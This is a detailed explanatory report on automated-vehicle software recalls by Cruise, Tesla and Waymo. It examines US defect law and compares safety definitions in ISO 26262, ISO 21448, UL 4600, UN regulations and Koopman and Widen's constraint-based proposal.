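Cruise recalled and updated the software in 300 vehicles after the bus crash and in 950 after the dragging. It said that its tests showed the bus error would not recur, and that its cars had driven over a million miles without a driver and had no other collision like the bus crash.

The second recall covered driverless software going back to October 2021. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the collision detection software could make a car pull over when this was "not the desired post-collision response". Cruise's early notes had referred to the "design response", but the report referred to the response the company desired, which is close to the wide reading of design intent. Cruise said that with the update, the car would have remained stationary on 2 October.

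Cruise estimated that without the update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about five million miles in total. If the estimate was right, the expected number of such collisions in that distance was between 0.05 and 0.5, and the probability of at least one was between

$$1 - e^{-0.05} \approx 5\% \quad \text{and} \quad 1 - e^{-0.5} \approx 39\%$$

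One crash is too little evidence to refute the estimate, but it casts doubt on the more optimistic end. The day after the crash, Vogt reportedly called it an "edge case", and he and another executive decided against grounding the fleet until engineers had a fix. Koopman objects to developers using their sense of what is far-fetched in place of systematic safety engineering. Cruise staff had described tracking the pedestrian through such a collision as "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical".

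The recall dealt only with what the car did after hitting her. It did not mention the acceleration while she was in the crosswalk or the lack of any response when the Nissan hit her. NHTSA had opened an investigation in October 2023 into whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians. Cruise gave the agency 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, including five collisions, three of which caused injuries. In all five, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the car had tried to avoid the collision. The agency closed the investigation in January 2025 without deciding whether the cars had been cautious enough. It cited the recall and noted that Cruise no longer had any cars driving themselves on public roads.

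## Can software that works as designed be legally defective?

Software that works as designed can be legally defective under US vehicle law. In January 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars over a feature that worked as its engineers had specified. The feature, called "rolling stop", was part of Full Self-Driving Beta, a driver-assistance system for ordinary streets. It let a car drive at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) through a junction with stop signs on every approach, without stopping first.

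Carmakers notify NHTSA of a recall on a standard form, where they describe the defect and its cause. Under "cause", Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) states that the function "is designed to allow" cars to go through an all-way stop without stopping completely, and lists the conditions. The driver had to have switched the feature on. The car had to be approaching the stop at less than 5.6 mph in good visibility, with no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists detected nearby. Every road into the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less. If any condition was not met, the car stopped completely.

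The feature had been on the road since October 2020, and Tesla knew of no crash, injury or field report connected with it. The company met with NHTSA twice in January 2022 and decided on the recall the day after the second meeting. It estimated that 100% of the recalled cars had the defect. The remedy was a software update that disabled the feature.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that "there were no safety issues" (Insurance Journal, 2022). But Tesla told owners in its letter, *Important Safety Recall*, that it "has decided that a defect, which relates to motor vehicle safety exists". Musk had a point about the physics, since a car travelling at 5.6 mph needs only about 40 centimetres to stop once it is braking at 8 m/s². But the car brakes only for what it has detected, and a full stop gives both the car and everyone else more time to detect what they missed at first.

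Rolling stop is a clearer example than Uber's action suppression of software that worked as designed. It was not a malfunction on the narrow reading of ISO 26262, and it is hard to call it one even on the wide reading, because rolling through the junction was the function's purpose and not a side effect of a detailed rule. It could count as an insufficiency of specification under ISO 21448, but the law treated it as a defect without relying on either standard.

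### What the law counts as a defect

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act requires manufacturers to recall vehicles with a safety defect, and NHTSA can order a recall if they don't. In its enforcement guidance bulletin on automated driving, NHTSA (2016) counts software, including later updates, as vehicle equipment under the act.

The statute defines a defect almost circularly, as including "any defect in performance, construction, a component, or material". But it lists performance separately from components, and it defines vehicle safety as protection from unreasonable risk due to a vehicle's "design, construction, or performance". Courts have supplied most of the rest of the definition in cases against General Motors.

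In *Wheels* (1975), a federal appeals court held that a vehicle or part is defective if it has "a significant number of failures in normal operation". The number must be more than trivial but need not be a large share of the total. Relevant facts include the failure rate, the rate for comparable parts, how much safe driving depends on the part, and how bad the harm is. The government does not have to find an engineering or manufacturing fault, because the record of what happened on the road can be enough. NHTSA adds that if it knows the root cause of a software hazard, a defect exists even if the software has never failed in use.

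A manufacturer could still object to the word "failures", because software that follows its specification has arguably never failed, whereas a broken wheel plainly has. NHTSA answers in its guidance that if software "creates or introduces an unreasonable safety risk", the risk itself "constitutes a defect compelling a recall". The courts had treated whether there is a defect and whether it is dangerous as separate questions, and NHTSA merges them. The statute's reference to performance supports the agency, but the guidance does not have the force of law, and the main rulings behind it concern hardware.

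The second question is whether the defect poses an unreasonable risk, which it does if it is likely to cause a "non-negligible" number of crashes, injuries or deaths in the future. In *Carburetors* (1977), a case about engine fires, the court held that even an "exceedingly small" number of injuries was too many for so serious a hazard. Fires and loss of control can count as safety defects however few injuries are expected.

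*Pitman Arms*, a steering case from the same year, went further, treating a defect that is "systematic and is prevalent" in a class of vehicles as, on its face, an unreasonable risk. Taken literally, that would cover nearly every software defect, since all cars with the same release behave alike. NHTSA does not apply it so strictly. In April 2026 it closed an inquiry into a Tesla feature for moving the car remotely, after incidents that involved no major crash, airbag deployment or towed vehicle. According to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026), the agency found the incidents too rare and too minor to justify further action. Tesla had also sent out six software updates by then. Electrek reports that NHTSA stressed that closing the inquiry was not a finding that no defect existed.

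Reasonably foreseeable misuse does not excuse the manufacturer. The court in *Wheels* called such misuse "ordinary abuse" and wrote that the act protects more than "careful drivers who fastidiously observed speed limits". The term can confuse readers familiar with ISO 21448, because that standard excludes "feature abuse" from its scope, while US law covers ordinary abuse. NHTSA's guidance gives the example of an electronic gear selector with so little feedback that drivers get out believing the car is in park. Another example is a partly automated system that lets drivers give up control but does not account for the possibility that a distracted driver will have to take it back.

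### Autopilot: cleared in 2017, recalled in 2023

Four months after publishing that guidance, NHTSA closed its inquiry into the Williston crash, in which a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a crossing truck. The inquiry covered 43,781 cars, and its stated concern was that automatic emergency braking or Autopilot "may not function as designed". NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017) reports no defect and no incident in which either system failed to function as designed. The system was not expected to brake for crossing traffic, and Tesla's braking was in line with the rest of the industry.

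Checking the system only against its own design could not have shown whether that design was defective, but NHTSA also ordered Tesla to explain what misuse it had considered. Tesla's engineers had considered that drivers might stop paying attention, fall asleep or become incapacitated, and had built in safeguards. NHTSA judged that these appeared to address the unreasonable risk, though it called distractions of more than seven seconds "uncommon, but foreseeable".

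The agency also calculated that the number of airbag-deployment crashes per mile fell by almost 40% after Tesla installed its steering function. That figure was weaker evidence than it looked because Tesla supplied the data and the rates covered all driving in the cars, whether or not Autopilot was on.

In August 2021, NHTSA opened an investigation because Teslas on Autopilot kept hitting stationary emergency vehicles (NHTSA, *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes*, 2022). By the time it closed the case, its concern had shifted from whether the system functioned as designed to whether Autopilot's controls were "insufficient to prevent crashes due to lack of driver engagement" (NHTSA, *Autopilot System Driver Controls*, 2024).

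Investigators reviewed 956 crashes and set aside 489, for instance because data were missing or another vehicle was at fault. The other 467 fell into three groups:

- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver had time to avoid or at least to hit less hard. Thirteen of these were fatal.
- In 145, the car left the road where grip was poor, such as on wet surfaces.
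- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had switched off the automatic steering by accident.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives more detail on the first group. In 109 crashes, investigators could determine how long the hazard had been visible. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, including 19 in which it was visible for ten seconds or more. Across 135 incidents, 82% of drivers did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. Yet the drivers had met Tesla's own criteria for being engaged, which means the monitoring worked as specified but the criteria were too lenient.

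NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other manufacturers' systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak monitoring with a system that drivers could use with few restrictions. In the other cars it tested, the assistance paused when drivers steered a little themselves, then resumed. Autopilot resisted and then switched its steering off, which could discourage drivers from helping to steer. The agency also criticised the name "Autopilot", which it had excluded from the 2017 inquiry.

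NHTSA began presenting its concerns to Tesla on 16 October 2023, according to the agency's *Information Request ID RQ24009*. On 12 December, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, covering every model with any version of Autopilot, because the controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse".

### Did the evidence change, or the concept?

Between 2017 and 2024, it was mainly the evidence that changed. Foreseeable misuse had been part of the law since 1975, and NHTSA's 2017 report cited both *Wheels* and the new guidance. At that point, NHTSA could ask whether Tesla had considered inattentive drivers and taken measures to address the problem. By 2024, it had hundreds of crashes from which to judge whether those measures worked.

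NHTSA's focus also moved from the braking system to the combination of car and driver. In July 2023 a Model Y in Warrenton, Virginia, hit the side of a truck turning across its path, much as in Williston. In 2017 the limits of emergency braking had helped to clear Tesla in a similar crash. In 2024 NHTSA used the Warrenton crash to illustrate the defect, because an attentive driver could have seen the truck in time and Autopilot had not kept the driver attentive. NHTSA could legally have made that argument in 2017, but it had much less evidence then.

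NHTSA still lacked a reliable crash rate. Tesla mostly receives data only from crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in 18% of the crashes that US police record. The 211 frontal crashes come to about one for every 9,600 recalled cars over more than five years. *Wheels* does not require a high rate, and NHTSA relied on the circumstances of the crashes. Those circumstances are good evidence that better monitoring would have prevented some of the crashes, but they do not show whether Autopilot made driving more dangerous overall.

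On the day it closed the investigation, NHTSA opened a recall query, its procedure for checking whether a remedy works. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily reverse it. When NHTSA tested cars with the cabin camera covered, warnings began the same way with or without the update, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). NHTSA also wanted to know why Tesla had released other updates for related problems without including them in the recall.

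Tesla's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 cars, or about 99%, as remedied. This means they have the new software. The defect was that drivers stopped watching the road, and the figure doesn't show whether the software changed that. If the recall had replaced a worn part, the same figure would be strong evidence that the defect was fixed, because a new part usually solves the problem.

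Full Self-Driving raises a different issue because complaints about it are often about the driving itself. In February 2023 Tesla recalled 362,758 cars because the system could behave unsafely at junctions. Fortune (2023) gives the example of going straight on from a turn-only lane. In March 2026 NHTSA's investigation of how the system copes with poor visibility moved to an "engineering analysis", the stage that typically comes before a recall.

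### Ford's BlueCruise

NHTSA opened an investigation of BlueCruise in April 2024, after the fatal crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia, and moved it to an engineering analysis in January 2025. Ford later stated that crash investigators had found no quality defects or equipment failures, but under *Wheels* a vehicle can be legally defective without either.

The case for a defect would start with Ford's decision to design the system not to respond to stationary objects at high speed. NHTSA puts the threshold at 62 mph (100 km/h), and the NTSB's report puts it at 65 mph. The monitoring system also accepted very brief glances at the road. If NHTSA knows why the cars behave as they do, it does not need to wait for many crashes. Ford could reply, following NHTSA's reasoning in 2017, that its emergency braking did well in the tests of the day, that the driver had to supervise, and that it had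 anticipated inattention and installed a camera to detect it. That last defence is weaker since the Autopilot investigation, in which NHTSA judged safeguards by how drivers behaved with them. But that investigation rested on hundreds of crashes, and NHTSA criticised Tesla partly for having weaker monitoring than its competitors, which is harder to say of Ford because of its camera.

### Waymo and the school buses

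A robotaxi has no driver whose misuse must be foreseen, so the question is only what the car does. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street beside a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and continued along its other side. NHTSA opened its investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), on the basis of a single media report of the incident. Because Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, the agency thought it highly likely that similar incidents had happened before.

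NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) defines the problem entirely by behaviour, such as passing a school bus while its stop arm is out, and doesn't mention a cause in the definition. In the same letter, NHTSA asks Waymo for the "failure mechanism(s)" and for any warning that the system "was malfunctioning", so its questions still use the vocabulary of broken parts. Tanya Topka, who heads NHTSA's defect investigations, also emailed the company to ask whether it had a software fix and, if so, "does Waymo plan to file a recall for the fix?"

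Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed on 10 December 2025 for 3,067 vehicles, explains why a car waiting for a school bus could drive on. The software had a feature for keeping out of the way of "priority vehicles", including buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 then changed how it predicted what other road users would do. Each was reasonable alone, but together they could lead the software to treat the waiting car as blocking the bus and drive it on to clear the way.

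The company left the form's "cause" field blank. Its account suggests an insufficiency of specification, because the software had no rule that put waiting for children ahead of not blocking a bus, and the fix added one. A coding error in the new prediction method would have produced the same behavior on the road, and the filing does not rule one out. The recall did not depend on which of the two was the cause.

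Waymo's illegal passing of school buses had led to 12 citations and no collisions. The company pointed out that its car could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board also looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. Such comparisons have some legal support, since a court in another General Motors case, *X-Cars* (1988), allowed comparison with similar vehicles. But human drivers break this rule often enough that matching them would be a low standard.

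### A fix that did not end the problem

All the affected cars had the new software by 17 November 2025. On 12 January 2026, another Waymo car encountered a school bus picking up children in Austin, Texas. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent Waymo's remote assistance staff a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

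The software had stopped the car and sent a sensible query to a person, who gave the wrong answer. An engineer who treated the car alone as the item would find little wrong with it, except perhaps that it gave the answer priority over data from its own cameras. NHTSA's letter had defined the system more broadly, to include anything "on or off the vehicle" that contributes to the automated driving. That definition probably covers the Michigan office where the person worked.

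On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query because most of the incidents reported during its investigation had happened after the fix. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). Incidents could have become rarer after the fix and still outnumbered the earlier ones, because Waymo had deployed the faulty release widely for only about two months before the fix, while almost a year passed between the fix and the query. The later incidents do show that cars kept passing school buses, and the query is meant to determine whether the cause was the original problem, another software problem, or remote staff.

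### Flooded roads and roadworks

Waymo issued two more recalls in the spring and summer of 2026. On 20 April an empty car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and kept going. This was the wrong response to a hazard the car had correctly perceived.

Waymo first remedied the 3,791 recalled systems by changing where and when the cars could drive, using weather restrictions and altered maps. In effect, it treated the defect as a mismatch between the software and its operational design domain, and corrected the domain first. NHTSA did not accept these changes as the final remedy. In *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), it told Waymo to amend its report with a description of the final remedy.

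The June recall covered 3,871 robotaxis. On two days in April, six cars in Phoenix had driven past ramp closure signs and into planned motorway roadworks. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes such behaviour to "inappropriately prioritizing" the avoidance of other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone".

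Under ISO 21448, a wrong priority would be an insufficiency of specification, while a failure to recognise roadworks would be a performance insufficiency. The law lets a manufacturer link the two with "and/or" and recall the cars for both. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) lists Waymo's restriction of motorway driving as an interim measure. Waymo began to resume motorway driving on 25 June as the new software reached the fleet. The update improved recognition of roadworks, changed the priorities and made cars slow down if they might be in roadworks. Waymo also gave remote staff more ability to help, though this depends on their giving the right answers.

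The table gives this reference's own classification of the five recalls with the most detailed public explanations.

| Recall | What the manufacturer described | Closest category in ISO 21448 | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla rolling stop, 2022 | A feature working as designed | Insufficiency of specification | Switch the feature off |
| Tesla Autopilot, 2023 | Controls too weak to prevent misuse | Reasonably foreseeable misuse | More effective warnings and controls |
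| Waymo school buses, 2025 | A courtesy rule triggered by new predictions | Insufficiency of specification, probably | Give waiting for the bus priority |
| Waymo flooded roads, 2026 | Slowing for deep water but not stopping | Insufficiency of specification | Restrict where and when cars drive |
| Waymo roadworks, 2026 | Wrong priorities or unrecognised roadworks | Both kinds of insufficiency | Improve recognition and priorities |

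The manufacturers did not cite a failed part in any of the five recalls. These recalls were chosen for their detail, so they cannot show how common such cases are among all recalls of automated driving systems, but they do show that the law does not treat such cases as exceptions.

### What a recall proves

A recall is primarily the manufacturer's decision. Tesla's report calls the rolling-stop recall voluntary, and it followed two meetings with an agency that could have ordered one. When the remedy is a free over-the-air update, a company may find it cheaper to concede a defect than to dispute it. None of these five recalls tested in court whether software that meets its specification can be defective. The guidance says it can, and companies have acted accordingly, which is good evidence of how the law works in practice but weaker evidence of how a judge would rule.

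A recall does not require that anyone has been hurt. The rolling stop and school bus behaviours led to recalls although neither had caused any known collisions. An injury is also not enough to establish a defect. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation because the crash alone was not enough to determine whether the risk was unreasonable or whether the child had appeared too late for the car to avoid.

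The absence of a recall proves even less, because manufacturers can change driving software at any time, and NHTSA has had to ask both Tesla and Waymo about fixes they had not filed as recalls.

In principle, the legal test can be applied before an accident, since *Carburetors* explains that the act exists to prevent injuries and not just to respond to them. In practice, NHTSA usually learns of a behaviour because cars have shown it in traffic. Rolling stop was in use for 15 months before its recall. Autopilot was in use for eight years before its recall, and for nearly seven of them the agency had the report of a fatal crash with an inattentive driver. Waymo reacted faster and identified the school bus problem about a month after the first known incident, but this problem also came to light through driving on public roads.

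The test also does little to help engineers find the next problem. Action suppression in the Tempe car might well have counted as a defect under the test, since the cause was known, the hazard was lethal and the operator's inattention was foreseeable. But an Uber engineer who read the statute in 2017 would have learned only that the car must not pose an unreasonable risk. The statute would not have led the engineer to check what happens to an object's tracking history when its label changes.

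## Which newer definitions of safety cover these crashes?

The main alternatives to ISO 26262's definition of a hazard don't require a malfunction, so they can all cover the Tempe crash. They differ in how much else they cover and in how much they help an engineer before a crash.

### A hazard with no stated cause

The shortest alternative is the general definition in ISO/IEC Guide 51, which defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm", whatever the cause. Under it, Uber's car was a hazard to Herzberg while it was heading toward her, regardless of what its specification contained.

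Guide 51 also defines harm more broadly than ISO 26262, which includes only injury to people. Guide 51, as Nolte and colleagues quote it, adds "damage to property or the environment". Under that definition, the Cruise car that ran into a bus at 10 mph did harm if it damaged the bus even slightly.

The drawback of Guide 51's definition is that nearly everything fits it. A perfectly driven car at 45 mph is a potential source of harm, and so is the kerb. Engineers can use the definition only to list hazards, and then have to estimate each risk and decide whether it is tolerable. Even so, listing Uber's action suppression as a hazard would have been useful, because on the narrow reading of ISO 26262 nobody had to rate its risk.

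Nolte and colleagues keep the general definition and classify the causes of hazards under it. In their model, a hazard such as hitting a pedestrian can come from an electronic failure or a functional insufficiency, and they also mention hacking and mechanical failures as sources. Each standard can then address one source without redefining the hazard.

### Functional and operational safety

UN Regulation 157 sets approval rules for Level 3 systems, which drive by themselves but can ask the driver to take over. A manufacturer needs both "functional safety" and "operational safety" to get approval. The first concerns hazards from "malfunctioning behaviour of electric/electronic systems", and the second concerns functional insufficiencies, the subject of ISO 21448. According to Putze and colleagues, the people who assess the system must be competent in ISO 21448.

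Waymo also treats dangers from the car's behaviour as a separate category, which it calls "behavioral safety". Nolte and colleagues equate this with the UN's operational safety and with the scope of ISO 21448. The match may not be exact, since ISO 21448 covers misuse by drivers at length and a robotaxi has no driver.

Most of the factors in the Tempe crash would count as operational. The unstable classification would be harder to categorize, because nobody knows whether a coding error caused it. This uncertainty matters less when one regulation covers both categories, since the manufacturer is responsible for the danger either way.

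Lawmakers can still put a danger in the wrong category. Germany's ordinance on approving autonomous vehicles, the AFGBV, requires a car at a junction to stay more than 3 seconds from any collision. A manufacturer that wants to go below 3 seconds must carry out a systematic safety evaluation, which is presumed adequate if it follows ISO 26262. But ISO 26262 does not cover how well a system performs when it works as specified, so it cannot be used to decide how small a gap is safe. Nolte and colleagues point out that too small a gap is clearly a functional insufficiency. The invented brake controller that waits until 0.8 seconds before impact could pass such an evaluation, because nothing in it malfunctions. Elsewhere, the AFGBV does accept compliance with ISO 21448 as the state of the art, according to Putze and colleagues.

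The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426, which covers Level 4 systems, follows the UN text closely but omits the words "electric/electronic systems" from its definition of functional safety. Nolte and colleagues warn that, read literally, this definition would include every source of danger. That seems too strong if the definition still mentions malfunctions, because it would then cover the danger from a snapped steering rod but not the danger from a braking rule that works as written.

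### How much risk is unreasonable?

Nolte and colleagues found that none of the UN, EU, German and British rules they reviewed explicitly defines "safety" or "risk". They inferred the meanings from context, focusing on whether each text treats safety as absolute (no risk) or relative (low enough risk).

| Rules | Risk allowed | Concerns other than injury |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 and EU Regulation 2022/1426 | No more than with a competent and careful human driver | Traffic rules |
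| Germany's AFGBV and road traffic act | None in some clauses, about as much as ordinary traffic in others | Traffic flow and traffic rules |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | No more than with careful and competent human drivers | Traffic offences and inconvenience to the public |

The German rules are the least consistent. One clause requires the authorities to revoke a permit if they cannot rule out danger to life and limb, which they cannot do for any car on a public road. Another allows risk up to the level typical of local traffic, and a third requires test cases showing that the vehicle is safer than human-driven ones. An engineer who has to trade caution against traffic flow cannot tell from these clauses which trade-offs are legal.

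The UN and EU texts judge whether a risk is unreasonable by comparing it with the risk from a carefully driven manual car. ISO 26262 lacks such a benchmark and refers instead to "societal moral concepts." A careful driver is a higher standard than an average one, since careful drivers do not pass school buses illegally.

However, the benchmark is based on the "overall level of risk", so a company could argue that its cars prevent enough ordinary crashes to outweigh an occasional bizarre one. By that reasoning, a robotaxi fleet could meet the benchmark even though one of its cars had dragged a woman along the road, which a careful driver who knew he had just hit somebody would not do.

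The British act partly avoids this problem by treating safety and legality separately. A vehicle drives "safely" if it meets an acceptable standard, and "legally" if its risk of committing a traffic offence is acceptably low. A car programmed to roll through stop signs would probably fail the second test, even if it hurt no one. Nolte and colleagues judged the act the most consistent of the texts they reviewed, but at the time of their review the government had not yet issued the detailed rules for applying it.

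### Safety as an argument the developer has to make

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, covers the whole vehicle. According to Koopman and Widen, a vehicle is safe under the standard if its remaining risk is acceptable "as defined by the safety case". A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The losses to consider include damage to property and the environment and injury to animals.

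UL 4600 strongly recommends adding up the risks from all hazards, which ISO 26262 does not explicitly require. The difference can be large. Suppose a developer accepts any hazard that seriously injures someone less than once in 100 million hours, and the car has 500 separate hazards, each exactly at that limit. Together they cause

$$500 \times 10^{-8} = 5 \times 10^{-6}$$

serious injuries per hour, or one every 200,000 hours. At an average of 30 mph, that is one every 6 million miles, even though every hazard passed.

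A weakness of UL 4600 is that the author of the safety case also decides what counts as acceptable. The standard limits this freedom with long lists of topics to consider. Uber could have written that an attentive operator would handle emergencies, but it would have needed evidence, and its own records of operators using their phones were evidence against that claim. A company in a hurry might not have presented that evidence fairly.

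The UN has now adopted the same approach for driverless cars. On 24 June 2026 its vehicle regulation forum, WP.29, voted for a regulation on automated driving systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The United Nations (2026) notified member countries on 28 July. Unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, the text will take effect in late January 2027 as Regulation No. 185.

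A parallel text, the Global Technical Regulation, is for members of a different agreement, including the United States. It doesn't automatically become US law. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each member is expected to start adding some or all of such a regulation to its own rules, or explain in writing why it cannot.

Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the draft's central principle is that a system must be "free from unreasonable safety risk" and drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. Regulation 157 uses the human driver as the standard for which risks are unreasonable. If the new text instead treats the two requirements as separate tests, a fleet that drives better than humans overall could still fail because of one unreasonable behaviour.

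How to apply the human benchmark is also unsettled. In May 2026 the UK proposed guidance under which manufacturers would explain how they determine and apply it. The proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), recognises both reference-driver and behaviour-based approaches. The choice could change how a crash like Cruise's is judged, because a comparison with a reference driver's reaction time covers only the first impact, while a rule about how careful drivers behave after hitting someone would cover the dragging.

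The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said the texts rely more on the developer's safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). UN News (2026) adds that the safety management system must cover the system's full life cycle and be audited. These requirements could cover decisions that ISO 21448 does not easily cover, such as Uber's removal of the second operator, but the new rules concern vehicle approval and might not apply to a test fleet.

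The regulation also covers more than injuries, since it has a provision on unreasonable disruption of traffic. Delegates were still revising the guidance for that provision in May 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). A robotaxi that stops safely but blocks a fire engine might breach it, while ISO 26262 has no term for the problem.

### Safety as a set of constraints

Koopman and Widen would redefine safety so that a system is acceptable if it "meets all safety constraints as shown by a safety case". A safety constraint is a limit that stakeholders place on risk or on some other aspect of the system. The absence of unreasonable risk becomes one constraint among several, which could also include obeying traffic law, staying within the operational design domain or not shifting danger onto a particular group.

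They argue that designers used to leave four jobs to the driver: handling unforeseen situations, keeping the vehicle within its limits, coordinating with other road users, and obeying legal and ethical rules. Without a driver, the system has to do all four, and safety definitions based on individual hazards cover those jobs poorly.

Koopman and Widen think lower total risk is not enough. In one of their hypothetical examples, automated cars halve the number of road deaths, but twice as many pedestrians die. With invented figures, 1,000 deaths a year, including 200 pedestrians, would become 500, including 400 pedestrians. Under a definition that counts only total deaths, this would be a large improvement. Koopman and Widen expect some of the people affected to reject this outcome, so their definition of risk includes patterns of losses as well as single events.

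Constraints can also replace an analysis that would be too large to finish. A developer can hardly calculate how one stationary robotaxi affects every emergency call in a city, but can more easily program the car to leave the traffic lanes when a fire engine with its siren on is nearby, even if the software detects no risk of a collision. This approach resembles STAMP, an accident model that treats safety as a control problem, but Koopman and Widen include legal and ethical limits as well as physical ones.

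Nolte and colleagues see little need for the new definition of risk. Existing definitions already allow for more than physical harm, and the most general one, from the risk management standard ISO 31000, is the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". They also think the proposed term "loss" mostly moves the complexity elsewhere, because it describes the effects of harm rather than the harm itself. They would widen "harm" to include violations of what stakeholders value, such as mobility or legality.

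The two proposals treat trade-offs differently. Nolte and colleagues want engineers to rank values and balance them against each other openly, and to record their reasons. The other proposal uses constraints, which the car has to meet. A company that saw legality as one value among several could defend rolling stops as a small breach that makes traffic smoother, but it could not use that defense if obeying stop signs were a constraint.

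Constraints can also conflict. After the October crash, there was a reason for the Cruise car to clear the road, but a much stronger reason for it to stay where it was. Koopman and Widen's definitions do not rank such constraints or specify which stakeholders can set them. Koopman and Widen also explicitly leave methods for finding hazards to others.

They suggest that their definitions might help with autonomous systems other than cars, though all of their evidence comes from vehicles. They expect similar problems in many safety-critical systems that lose a closely attentive human who could keep the machine within its limits, or at least take the blame when equipment fails. Their most specific example is medical devices, for which the standard ISO 14971 bases safety on an "intended use". An autonomous device would itself have to prevent misuse that no doctor or nurse could reasonably monitor.

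### The cases under each definition

The table shows this report's own application of the definitions. "School buses" refers to the 2025 Waymo recall. For UL 4600, the table lists a claim that the developer's safety case would have had to support.

| Case | ISO 26262, narrow reading | Guide 51 | Operational or behavioural safety | UL 4600 | Koopman and Widen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | No, except possibly the classification | Yes | Yes | One operator is enough | Yes: do not drive on towards a person |
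| Williston | No | Yes | Yes, if inattention is foreseeable misuse | Drivers will supervise | Yes: stay within the design domain |
| Cruise dragging | Disputed | Yes | Mostly; the map error is disputed | Pulling over reduces risk | Yes: locate the person before moving |
| Rolling stops | No | Yes, but the risk may be tolerable | Disputed | Breaking the law is acceptable here | Yes: obey stop signs |
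| School buses | No, unless a coding error was the cause | Yes | Yes, unless a coding error was the cause | Illegal passing is rare enough | Yes: stop for school buses |

In Williston, a truck driver failed to yield, but Guide 51 allows for more than one source of harm, so the Tesla can be a source even if the truck was one too. The driver was supposed to make up for Autopilot's limits, but under ISO 21448 those limits still belong under operational safety if the driver's inattention was foreseeable misuse. Failing to watch the road is among the most foreseeable kinds of misuse. On a separate question, Koopman and Widen want a system designed only for limited-access highways to itself prevent drivers from using it on roads with cross-traffic.

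The Cruise entries depend mostly on unpublished requirements and on whether the map is part of the system. Neither issue matters under Guide 51 or the constraint because they don't depend on the cause.

The definitions differ most on rolling stops. An engineer could accept that the car was a potential source of harm and still judge the risk tolerable, given the low speed and the lack of known crashes. Operational safety has the same difficulty, because it covers only unreasonable risk. A careful driver stops at a stop sign, but that does not prove that rolling through an apparently empty junction raises the overall risk. Regulation 157 would cover the feature more easily, because it separately requires the car to obey traffic rules.

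Koopman and Widen would call the feature a safety problem even if a study found that it reduced rear-end collisions. They argue that people would still see automated law-breaking as an unreasonable risk, and that the company could face a negligence claim if the car hit a pedestrian it had not detected. A critic could reply that this is a good legal reason to stop at the sign, but that calling every offence a safety problem makes the word "safety" less useful. The constraint gives the clearest answer of the five, though mainly because it relies on the traffic code.

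The school bus cases show another advantage of a definition that doesn't depend on the cause. To apply a definition based on faults or technical limits to the Austin incident, an analyst first has to decide whether the remote worker who gave the wrong answer was part of the system. The car broke the constraint regardless of that decision, because it passed the bus.

### One definition or several?

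A narrow definition of a hazard is practical because engineers can finish the analysis. An emergency brake can fail to brake, brake without reason, or brake too late or too weakly. A supplier can work through this short list without knowing anything about the streets where the car will drive. If the definition covered every potential source of harm, the supplier would have to analyse a city's traffic or assume that someone else was doing it.

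Koopman and Widen concede part of this. They think it unreasonable to expect designers to assess every risk before release, and they warn that a large share of the danger may come from a great many hazards that are each very rare. An invented example gives an idea of the scale. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of dangerous situation, and a car meets each kind once in a billion miles on average. It then meets one of them every 100,000 miles. In 5 million miles of testing, roughly what Cruise's driverless cars had covered, it would meet about

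$$10{,}000 \times \frac{5 \times 10^{6}}{10^{9}} = 50$$

nearly all of different kinds. Solving all 50 would remove only about 0.5% of the danger. A wider definition would put the other 9,950 within the scope of the analysis but would not find them, which is why Koopman and Widen want the work to continue for as long as the cars are on the road.

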